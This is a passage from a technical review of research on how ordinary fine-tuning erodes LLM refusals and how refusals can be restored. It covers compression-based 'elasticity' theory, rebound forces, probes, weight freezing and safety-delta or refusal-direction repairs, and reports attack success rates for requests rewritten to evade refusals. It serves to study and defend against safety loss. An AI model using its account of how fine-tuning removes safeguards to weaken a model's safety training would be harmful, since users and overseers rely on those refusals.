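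Fine-tuning on Alpaca generally damaged safety more at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes, but more passes over the data did not always increase the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because overfitting also makes a model worse at answering harmful questions. A low harm score can therefore reflect lost capability rather than safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers were too incoherent for a reliable safety verdict.

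### The same effect in newer models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent measurement in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each of five harmless datasets, using three random seeds per dataset. They counted a run as weakening refusal if the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

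| Model | Compliance before | Runs that weakened refusal | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9 runs) | 0.3–1.4% (6 runs) |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9) | 1.4–3.8% (6) |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% (6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% (11) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10) | 0.3–8.3% (5) |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7) | 0.7–11.1% (8) |
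| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9) | 0.3–2.8% (6) |

The effect depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. Excluding the last model in the table, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions hardly changed compliance, except in OLMo 2, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26.

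Cao and colleagues also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three instruction datasets, which raised compliance to between 41% and 84%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on even fewer examples, only 100 from Alpaca, led the instruction-tuned Llama 3 to comply with 75.4% of harmful requests.

The basin measurements suggest one explanation for this dependence on the data: safety collapses once fine-tuning moves the weights out of the region where the model refuses, which happens soonest when they move in a steep direction. This fits the results, but it doesn't let us predict which data will push the weights in a steep direction. Two other theories try to derive the loss of safety from the training process itself.

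### Elasticity and data compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a text compressor. A token that the model assigns a probability of 1/8 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode, so better prediction means better compression. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by favouring the largest dataset.

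Let $D_1$ be the pre-training data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ the new fine-tuning data. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly it compresses them, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, their main theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". (The definition of $\gamma$ in the paper has the wrong sign for this reading, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) Suppose the pre-training data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data. If fine-tuning costs the model 0.0001 bits per token on pre-training text, it costs roughly 1 bit per token on alignment text, which halves the typical probability of each token in a safe answer. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end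 to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets pooled, whereas real models train on them in sequence. In a model fitted to the pooled data, the alignment examples would have almost no weight from the start, yet real chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests. Recent training evidently counts for much more than its share of the data. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for each dataset, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main theoretical limitation.

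In one of their experiments, they saved three successive checkpoints from a fine-tuning run, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 going from the third checkpoint to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third. But some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the two losses in each pair come from different texts, so the earlier checkpoint's answers may just be easier to predict.

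In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested the return to old behaviour more directly by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training. Elasticity predicts the TinyLlama result, but so does the progressive sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found, since longer pre-training made their models more fragile under any change to the weights.

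Newer evidence suggests that dataset size can't be the main factor. The theorem accounts for the amount of new data but not its content, yet Cao and colleagues got very different results from Alpaca and GSM8K using 1,600 examples each time. *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes two versions of Llama 3, Align-256 and Align-10k, presumably named for the number of safety examples they were trained on. Neither complied with any harmful requests at first. After 100 Alpaca examples, Align-256 complied with 85.7% and Align-10k with 59.6%, so more safety training appears to have helped. Ji and colleagues reversed the training with unsafe answers instead of harmless ones, which may explain the disagreement. Two other acquired skills declined much less than safety did, which a theory based only on dataset size doesn't explain.

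### A rebound force and a driving force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how one training step changes the probability of a safe answer. Their simplest case is a model that answers with a single token. Some tokens, such as those that begin a refusal, count as aligned. Let $\pi_i$ be the model's probability for token $i$, and $S$ the total probability of the aligned tokens. Let $p_i$ be the share of training examples in which token $i$ is the correct answer.

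The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. Gradient descent raises the score of token $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(p_i - \pi_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A token's score rises if it is more common in the training data than in the model's output, and falls if it is less common. This formula assumes that training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others, which Huang, Chen and Dong call the identity kernel.

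The aligned tokens gain probability as a group if their scores rise more, on average, than those of the other tokens. To first order,

$$\Delta S = S(1-S)\left(\sum_i a_i\,\Delta z_i - \sum_j b_j\,\Delta z_j\right)$$

Here $a_i = \pi_i/S$ is the probability of token $i$ given that the answer is aligned, and $b_j = \pi_j/(1-S)$ is the corresponding probability for a token that is not aligned. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

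$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i a_i p_i - \sum_j b_j p_j}_{\text{driving force}} \;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force depends on the training data and is positive if the data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The rebound force depends only on the model's current probabilities, and its sums of squares measure how concentrated those probabilities are.

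Suppose a model puts 90% probability on refusing and the other 10% on a single token. It is then fine-tuned on an unrelated answer to which it gives almost no probability, so the driving force is close to zero. The result depends on whether the 90% is on one refusal token or split evenly among four.

| | One refusal token | Four refusal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares for refusals | 1² = 1 | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 |
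| Rebound force | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8 | −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.125 |
| Change in $S$ when $\eta = 0.1$ | −0.0072 | −0.0011 |

The concentrated model loses safety 6.4 times as fast because each step lowers a token's score in proportion to its current probability. A single token at 90% therefore has its score lowered four times as much as each of four tokens at 22.5%.

The rebound force is the part of the ordinary training step that comes from the model's existing predictions. Its formula does not refer to pre-training, although the name suggests a pull back towards the pre-trained model. With the driving force held at zero, the rebound force is zero at $S = 0.5$ for the concentrated model and at $S = 0.8$ for the other, whatever their history. The force can also act in either direction. It would be +0.8, for example, if a model gave 90% of its probability to one harmful token and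 10% to one refusal. If the training data matched the model's own output exactly, the driving and rebound forces would cancel and nothing would change.

For longer answers, Huang, Chen and Dong add up the effects over all token positions, weighting each by the probability that the model reaches it. They also replace the identity kernel with a general matrix $K$, which describes how much training on one prompt and token changes the scores for another. When the training data is harmless, its prompts differ from the harmful requests, so any damage depends on $K$. In principle, $K$ could explain why Alpaca does more harm than GSM8K. But it is far too large to compute for a real language model, so the theory doesn't yet predict which datasets are dangerous.

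The derivation keeps only effects proportional to the learning rate, so it applies to small steps, and it assumes that the relative structure of $K$ stays stable during fine-tuning. The experiments stay close to these conditions, with learning rates at most a twentieth of what Qi and colleagues used for Llama, but ordinary fine-tuning may not. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives an effect that a first-order theory leaves out, in which the curvature of the loss gradually turns training towards the directions that safety depends on. Early in training, the damage to safety then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time could do sixteen times the damage.

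### Losing safety and learning it again

Huang, Chen and Dong tested their predictions by training models in alternating directions. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, which they first trained briefly on Alpaca. In the main safety experiment, they trained Llama and Gemma to give safe answers to harmful prompts, then unsafe answers, then safe ones again. Each stage used 8,192 examples.

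Safety quickly fell to its starting level in the second stage, however long the first had lasted. Similarly, models trained to give bad advice soon stopped when the researchers retrained them on good advice. Both results are consistent with a rebound force that opposes the model's current behavior. But the second-stage data also trained the models to reverse their behavior, so we can't tell from these results how much of the reversal was due to rebound.

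A better test varied how narrow the set of safe answers was. One set of models learned to answer every harmful prompt with the same sentence, another learned ten different refusals, a third learned full answers written by Qwen3 8B, and a fourth learned those answers rewritten in ten styles. Compared at the same level of safety, models trained on narrower sets lost safety faster. This was true even when the second stage used only Alpaca, the case closest to the worked example. The four datasets also differed in length and content, so narrowness may not be the only cause. Still, a developer who wants refusals to last has some reason to train on varied ones.

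To make the comparison fair, the researchers stopped the second stage when a model's safety rate was within half a percentage point of its level before the first stage. By then, the model behaved as if it had lost everything it had learned. Surprisingly, it relearned safety faster in the third stage than it had first learned it, and the longer the first stage had been, the faster it relearned. The same thing happened with bad advice and with positive or negative film reviews.

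Something from the first stage must therefore have remained in the weights. Huang, Chen and Dong looked for it by measuring the probability the models assigned to the safe answers from that stage. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. These values correspond to typical probabilities per token of about 25%, 32% and 35%. The pattern was the same for all three random seeds.

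Some of this rise is probably unrelated to safety. The model that skipped the first stage also skipped the second, and the second stage's training on unsafe answers to the same kind of prompt could also make safe answers easier to predict. The safe answers all came from Qwen3 8B, so the models may have retained little more than Qwen3 8B's writing style. Repeating the third stage with safe answers from a different model would show how much of the faster relearning depends on style.

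Even so, the result counts against the idea that the second stage erased the first. The theory offers a possible explanation. Training can change $S$, the overall chance of a safe answer, or it can change which safe and unsafe answers the model prefers, and those preferences can stay changed after $S$ returns to its old value. If the preferred safe answers still resemble the training data, the driving force is larger the next time. For the same reason, a model trained to stop giving bad advice may start again after only a few steps of training on bad advice, and a test of its behaviour beforehand would not reveal this.

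### Harmful requests remain recognisable

Cao and colleagues looked for erasure differently, using probes (simple linear classifiers that read a model's activations). A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does but no longer refuses. To find out which, they trained the probes to tell the two kinds of request apart in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

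They read the activations at two points. At the last token of the request itself, the probes worked as well as they had before fine-tuning in all 138 models. The gap between harmful and harmless requests was 97% to 113% of its original size, even in a version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The other point was the last token before the answer begins, which is part of the standard markers for the start of the assistant's turn. There, runs that had weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original gap, compared with 87% in the other runs. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, moving furthest when the model went on to comply. Across all the models, the gap was smaller where compliance had risen more (correlation −0.87). New probes trained on the weakened models recovered 67% of the gap, so part of the apparent loss was only a rearrangement.

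So the models still represent a request as harmful after they stop refusing it. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning didn't erase that representation, but weaker evidence that the safety training itself survives. Cao and colleagues note that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training. Safety training mainly adds the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and the activations changed at that step. The probes also worked less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, where models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the gap at the end of the request. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information it detects.

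Together, the two sets of experiments favour suppression over erasure. They agree with Glass and colleagues' finding in the opposite direction, that models with suppressed refusals recovered them after only a few hundred examples.

### Adding safety examples and freezing weights

The simplest protection is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, which is four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. The few refusals in ordinary data may provide similar protection, since the unedited models that Glass and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenOrca refused about as often as before, or more often. But their training differed from that of Qi and colleagues in many other ways, so this is only weak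 evidence.

Another approach is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found that this only partly works. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse, averaged over plain requests and requests rewritten in three ways to get past refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-trained Llama 2 7B had a rate of 53.8%. Freezing 10% of the weights reduced it to 34.0%, freezing 30% to 21.4% and freezing 50% to 18.4%.

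They argue that freezing weights is not enough because safety depends on combinations of weights, not on individual ones. Suppose a unit has weights (1, 2), and harmful requests always reach it as the input (0.6, 0.8). Its output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the model needs this value to refuse. If we freeze the second, more important weight and training lowers the first to 0, the output still falls to 1.6.

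Their method, WSR-Tune, freezes the combination instead. In the example, it rewrites the weights as components along (0.6, 0.8) and the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which are 2.2 and −0.4. It then freezes the 2.2 and lets training change the −0.4. If training raises −0.4 to 0.6, the ordinary weights become (1.8, 1.4). Both have changed, but the output for a harmful request is still 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 2.2.

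For a real layer, the method collects the layer's inputs while the model processes harmful prompts and refusals, and finds the perpendicular directions $U$ that account for most of their variation. It rewrites the weight matrix as

$$\tilde{W} = WU$$

and uses gradients on the safety examples to choose which entries of $\tilde{W}$ to freeze, 10% by default. Finding the directions took about 10 minutes for Llama 2 7B, compared with 39 minutes for the fine-tuning itself. On the safety-trained Llama 2 7B, this brought attack success down to 14.7%, lower than freezing half of the ordinary weights.

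The next table shows results for chat models, with attack success first and accuracy on the new maths task second.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20.8% / 41.2% | 6.9% / 39.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 10.0% / 45.9% | 1.4% / 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.3% / 12.1% | 5.6% / 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 3.6% / 67.3% | 2.7% / 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4% / 69.8% | 5.0% / 70.8% |

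The method clearly helped the Llama 2 models. The newer models had less damage to prevent, and their improvements of 0.4 to 3.7 points come from a single random seed. Cao and colleagues found that compliance typically varied by 5 points between seeds. On Llama 3.1, simply mixing in safety examples did almost as well, with 6.2% attack success and 14.0% accuracy.

Kim and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a fixed list. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this kind of matching misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and misses more in some models than in others because their styles differ. However, Kim and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage when another language model judged the answers.

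It is less certain that the new coordinates are responsible for the improvement. On Llama 2 7B Chat, freezing important weights in the ordinary way reduced attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%, most of the improvement, with slightly higher accuracy at 40.4%. The amount frozen also made little difference, since WSR-Tune reached 6.8% attack success with only 1% of the entries frozen. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the optimizer, which scales its steps separately for each coordinate, so it behaves differently once the coordinates change. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would test this.

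The method's design also limits its protection. The frozen entries covered 53% of the activity that safety examples produced in the layers, but also 36% of the activity from maths problems, so the two kinds of activity are only partly separable. The guarantee in the worked example depends on harmful requests still arriving as (0.6, 0.8), and training can alter that input by changing earlier layers. The same can happen to facts edited with AlphaEdit.

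All of these methods depend on the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can leave every weight free to change. If careless fine-tuning has already weakened a model, whoever receives it can only repair it.

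## Restoring safety by adding a weight delta after fine-tuning

The repair that takes the least compute is to measure safety as a weight delta on the original chat model and add it to the fine-tuned model whose safety has weakened. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria introduced this approach in 2024 as RESTA. It needs three models: the chat model, a copy of it that no longer refuses harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model to be repaired.

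$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The strength $\gamma$ is usually 0.5 or 1. Some versions also drop part of the delta's entries and scale up the rest.

The delta is transferred between closely related models, so their hidden units should correspond. The size of the correction is a bigger worry, because the delta is the difference between two reference models, which need not match what a particular fine-tune lost. Suppose refusal depends on one component of the weights, which is 2 in the chat model and 0 in the unsafe copy, so the delta is 2. If a fine-tune lowered the component to 0.5, adding the delta brings it to 2.5, close to the original. If the fine-tune left it at 2, the result is 4, and the model may start refusing harmless requests. If the fine-tune pushed it down to −3, the result is −1, and the model still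 complies with harmful requests.

### A fixed correction for different amounts of damage

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) gave chat models extra safety training and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get the delta. They then fine-tuned the original chat models for one pass on harmless data and added the delta. The table shows the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests.

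| Model and fine-tuning data | Chat model | Fine-tuned | With delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% |

The three Llama 3.1 models each gained 19 to 21 points, regardless of how much they had lost. The maths model therefore ended well above the original chat model, and the other two below it. We would expect a near-constant gain from a correction of fixed size, but it may be partly luck, since these are single runs and the smaller Llama gained 54 points.

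Raising the delta's strength helps badly damaged models but harms others. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA to two models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and the other on harmless dialogue summaries. As they increased the strength, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. A company that used one strength for many customers' models would therefore have to leave some models unsafe or make others worse at their tasks.

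### Keeping only part of the safety delta

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, blame this cost on parts of the delta that have nothing to do with refusing. Their method runs 128 harmful requests with refusals through the chat model, records each layer's outputs, and finds the perpendicular directions $U$ that account for most of the variation. It then keeps only the part of the delta $\delta$ that writes along those directions:

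$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,UU^{\top}\delta$$

(The full method also gives the strongest directions extra weight.)

Zhou and colleagues keep enough directions to reach a set share of the total entropy. If three directions account for shares $p$ of 70%, 20% and 10% of the squared activity, their entropy terms $-p\ln p$ are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first two directions cover 90% of the activity but only 71% of the entropy, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps all three. At that threshold, the share of directions kept differs by more than 30 percentage points between two matrices in the same layer of Llama 3.1. At least one of them therefore keeps over 30% of its directions, which makes "low-rank" a loose description.

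Zhou and colleagues compared the method with RESTA on models fine-tuned on 50,000 task examples with harmful examples mixed in. Each cell gives the task score, then the refusal rate on AdvBench. The task score is accuracy for sorting news and questions by topic, and overlap with reference answers for the medical task.

| Model and task | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 86% / 4% | 69% / 51% | 85% / 100% |
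| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 63% / 4% | 25% / 33% | 64% / 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 53% / 11% | 27% / 91% | 50% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 91% / 9% | 92% / 99% | 92% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions | 68% / 20% | 63% / 94% | 68% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 52% / 21% | 43% / 99% | 50% / 99% |

RESTA did quite well on Qwen and badly on Llama, where it often reduced accuracy a lot and the model still answered many harmful requests. LSSF did well on both. But in another experiment in the same paper, the unmodified Llama 3.1 refused only 87% of AdvBench requests, so a repaired model that refuses 99% or 100% is refusing more than the original did. The task scores wouldn't show whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

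A separate test provides the best evidence that the discarded part does harm. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 extra training against jailbreaks, which raised AdvBench refusals to 98% but cut its IFEval score from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the selected part of the resulting weight change to the original model, AdvBench refusals again reached 98% and IFEval stayed at 81.9.

They also conclude that the directions used for safety stay stable during fine-tuning. They infer this from the success of the repair and did not compare the directions before and after fine-tuning. The repair's success shows that the old directions still affect refusals, but not that they are still the best ones.

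### How much of the correction is needed

Shrinking a repair does not necessarily weaken its effect in proportion. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold to 0.5, refusals were incomplete with the remaining directions at normal strength. Refusals came close to the chat model's level only when they gave those directions more than 2.5 times their normal weight.

The main method in *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) repairs the fine-tuned model by training it for ten passes on a single example of a refusal, so it isn't transfer in the strict sense. Fine-tuning on harmless database queries raised the share of harmful requests to which Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers from 1.5% to 18.5%, and the repair reduced it to zero. For Mistral 7B the share went from 23.6% to 34.5% and then to 17.0%, and for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.1% to 27.0% and then to 9.7%. Accuracy on the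 queries changed by at most 0.2 points.

In a second version, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient for the refusal example, kept only its strongest directions, and added them directly to the weights. They varied the strength of this addition on a Llama 2 7B model whose training data had included 100 harmful examples. Harmful answers stayed common at low strengths and dropped sharply to near zero above 0.8. Above 1.2, the model refused so many harmless requests that its task score fell quickly. They recommend a strength of about 1.0 to 1.2. This range is narrow and may not be the same for a model with different damage.

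The threshold resembles the result of adding half a chat delta, which left one Chinese model answering nearly half of the insult prompts unsafely. We learn little about a full repair by testing a weakened one, and a repair could stop working even when later training has only partly undone it.

Zhang and colleagues report that one example is enough to restore safety regardless of the amount of harmful fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues did not find this in their tests. When they applied the same repair after full fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, only 13% of Llama 3.1's answers and 2% of Qwen3.5 9B's were safe. The repair also cut the accuracy of a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless database queries from 81% to 19%. The two groups used different data and judges, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

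### A patch trained for many damaged versions

Li and colleagues argue that the delta itself needs to change, because a correction fitted to one set of weights may not fit another. Their method, TRACE, simulates a fine-tuning run that gradually weakens refusals and trains one LoRA patch $\phi$ alongside it. At each stage $\theta_t$, the patch learns to restore refusals while keeping task answers correct. In effect, it tries to minimise

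$$\sum_t L(\theta_t + \phi)$$

where $L$ is the loss on refusals and task examples together. The developer makes the patch once per chat model, in about 21 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, and adds it to every descendant at full strength.

To see whether the many stages mattered, they trained other patches on a single set of weights and tested them all on fine-tuned models.

| Weights used to train the patch | Safe answers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
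|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6% | 68.3% |
| Original chat model only | 16.0% | 65.9% |
| Final simulated stage only | 9.0% | 66.4% |
| All stages | 100.0% | 68.0% |

The patch trained only on the chat model may have failed because that model already refuses harmful requests, which leaves little to learn. That explanation doesn't apply to the patch trained on the final stage, which had plenty of lost safety to restore but still didn't help models damaged in a different way. This is the clearest sign that safety corrections can fail to transfer even between closely related models.

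In the main tests, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B answered between 1% and 20% of harmful requests safely. With the patch, they answered 94% to 100% safely, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points. The patch also improved RESTA, which suggests that simple addition can work with the right delta. When Li and colleagues replaced RESTA's delta with the patch and varied the strength again, they reached 97.8% safe answers for the harmful fine-tune with a summary score of 46.3% for the harmless one.

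The damage from fine-tuning looks smaller under a second judge. For unpatched models trained only on harmful data, the first judge rated at most 18% of answers safe, while the second counted refusals to 23%, 58% and 43% of requests, depending on the dataset. After the patch, the second judge counted refusals to between 94% and 100% of requests. The patch works by both judges' ratings. Li and colleagues leave refusals of borderline harmless requests to future work, which matters because the patch was trained to answer every harmful request with one fixed sentence.

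### Putting the original refusal direction back

Two methods from 2026 do not need an unsafe copy. Both estimate a refusal direction from the original chat model's activations and strengthen it in the descendant's weights, using the plus-sign version of the edit that Glass and colleagues used to make responses brief. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) applies this edit unchanged, and its main versions use a separate direction for each layer.

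Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, restrict the edit to directions that are active on harmful requests:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,r r^{\top}UU^{\top}W$$

Here $r$ is the chat model's refusal direction, and $U$ comes from running harmful requests through the fine-tuned model. A harmless request should produce little activity along $U$, so the edit should add little. But in practice $U$ is large, containing 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 possible directions for the Llama models, so it restricts the edit only slightly.

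The values of $\alpha$ also can't be compared with the strengths used in other methods until the length of $r$ is known. For Gemma 2, $\alpha$ is 0.01, which would increase the component along $r$ by 1% if $r$ had length one. But the formula uses $r$ before normalisation, and if its length were 20, the same $\alpha$ would increase the component by 0.01 × 20² = 4 times its original size, or 400%.

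Chhabra and colleagues tested public fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions.

| Model | Plain requests | Requests from the model's own field | Automated attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
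| Llama 2, medical | 0 → 0 | 28.78 → 11.56 | 31 → 6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 8.45 → 7.05 | 62 → 47 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.44 | 36 → 0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 71.83 → 7.04 | 66 → 1 | +1.3 |

The Llama models still refused plain harmful requests after fine-tuning, so for them this mostly tested whether the delta could strengthen refusals. The Llama finance model improved on only two prompts out of 142. The Gemma finance model had lost many more of its refusals and recovered nearly all of them. Scores on tests of each model's own field rose or fell by at most 3.3 points. On five general tests of reading and reasoning, the largest loss was 5 points, by the Gemma finance model on yes-or-no questions. On a test of longer conversations, the same model's score for sticking to earlier instructions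 fell from 29.4% to 13.0%, though its other three scores on that test rose slightly.

A repair that restores general safety may still miss a danger specific to the model's task. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. A weight repair raised it to 93.5%. On prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate from 8.3% to zero, and the repair raised it only to 4.2%. Those percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, so the recovery was probably a single refusal.

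Han and Takahashi tested one direction per family on eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B, most of them public fine-tunes by third parties. On average, the Llama models scored 4.9 points below the official chat model on safety, and the repair added 8.5 points. The eight include the pre-trained model, which never had the chat training; without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The Qwen models had not lost safety on average. Their largest loss, 20.1 points, came from refusing too many harmless requests, which a stronger refusal direction is unlikely to fix. So it is worth measuring what a fine-tune has changed before repairing it.

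### Whether the safety direction moves

All of these methods except the one-example repair assume that a direction or delta measured before fine-tuning still has the same effect afterwards. Han and Takahashi tested this assumption by estimating the refusal direction at one fixed layer of each fine-tuned model and computing its cosine similarity with the original direction. The cosines ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in the Llama family and from 0.71 to 0.98 in the Qwen family.

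If a model's refusals depend on a new direction at angle $\varphi$ to the original, adding an amount $a$ along the original direction moves the model by $a\cos\varphi$ along the new direction and by $a\sin\varphi$ perpendicular to it. The table shows how far a correction of size 1 would move the model in each of these ways, given the measured values.

| Cosine | Angle | Useful part | Sideways part |
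|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11° | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.71 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.18 | 80° | 0.18 | 0.98 |

At 45 degrees, a repair would need about 1.4 times the strength for the same effect. At 80 degrees, it would need more than five times the strength, and nearly all of the change would be in directions other than the intended one. The Llama group includes the pre-trained model, though, so the group's lowest cosine may not come from fine-tuning.

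Han and Takahashi found that the cosine of the angle was only weakly related to the overall loss across safety, cyber misuse, false refusals and general ability. One Qwen model trained for coding lost 13.5 points on safety even though its refusal direction barely changed.

Chhabra and colleagues examined why the original direction can still work. In their Llama 2 medical model, the best place to measure the direction had moved from layer 14 to layer 13, and from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from last. They strengthened either the original direction or the newly measured one at layer 13. The automated attack succeeded 31% of the time without a repair, 25% with the new direction and 4% with the original. So measuring the direction again after fine-tuning, the natural response to drift, gave a much weaker repair than using the original.

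They trace this to the last token, where the model begins its answer. There, the original direction responded much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones, while the new direction distinguished them only weakly. Fine-tuning had also reduced the layer's output along each direction by about a quarter, almost entirely because earlier layers were passing it a weaker signal rather than because its own weights had changed. This fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that weakened models still recognise harmful requests, and it suggests that these repairs amplify a surviving signal more than they replace a missing one.

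The comparison covers only one model, and the two directions came from different token positions, so it doesn't isolate drift. I conclude only that a direction can move far in some descendants, and that a measured move does not by itself mean the old repair will fail.

### Repaired models under further training

Zhou and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Chhabra and colleagues all tested their repaired models, but none of them trained those models again. Li and colleagues did vary the length of fine-tuning before the patch, and even with up to 30 passes, the patched model still gave at least 98.7% safe answers.

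The repairs may well wear off with further fine-tuning, since ordinary chat models lose refusals when people fine-tune them on Alpaca and a repaired model has no obvious extra protection. TRACE may be especially vulnerable, because Huang, Chen and Dong found that models taught a single fixed refusal lost safety faster than models taught varied ones. But an overshoot like the one Seth and colleagues saw after maths fine-tuning might leave some margin.

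A direct test would train a repaired model and the original chat model on the same harmless data and compare their refusal rates at regular intervals. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to keep the patch as a separate file, remove it before any new training, and add it back afterwards. Han and Takahashi designed their adapter to be detachable, and applying a TRACE patch takes less than half a second. The refusals still need testing each time, since the old patch may no longer work on the newly trained model.

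## Harmful changes inherited or carried between models

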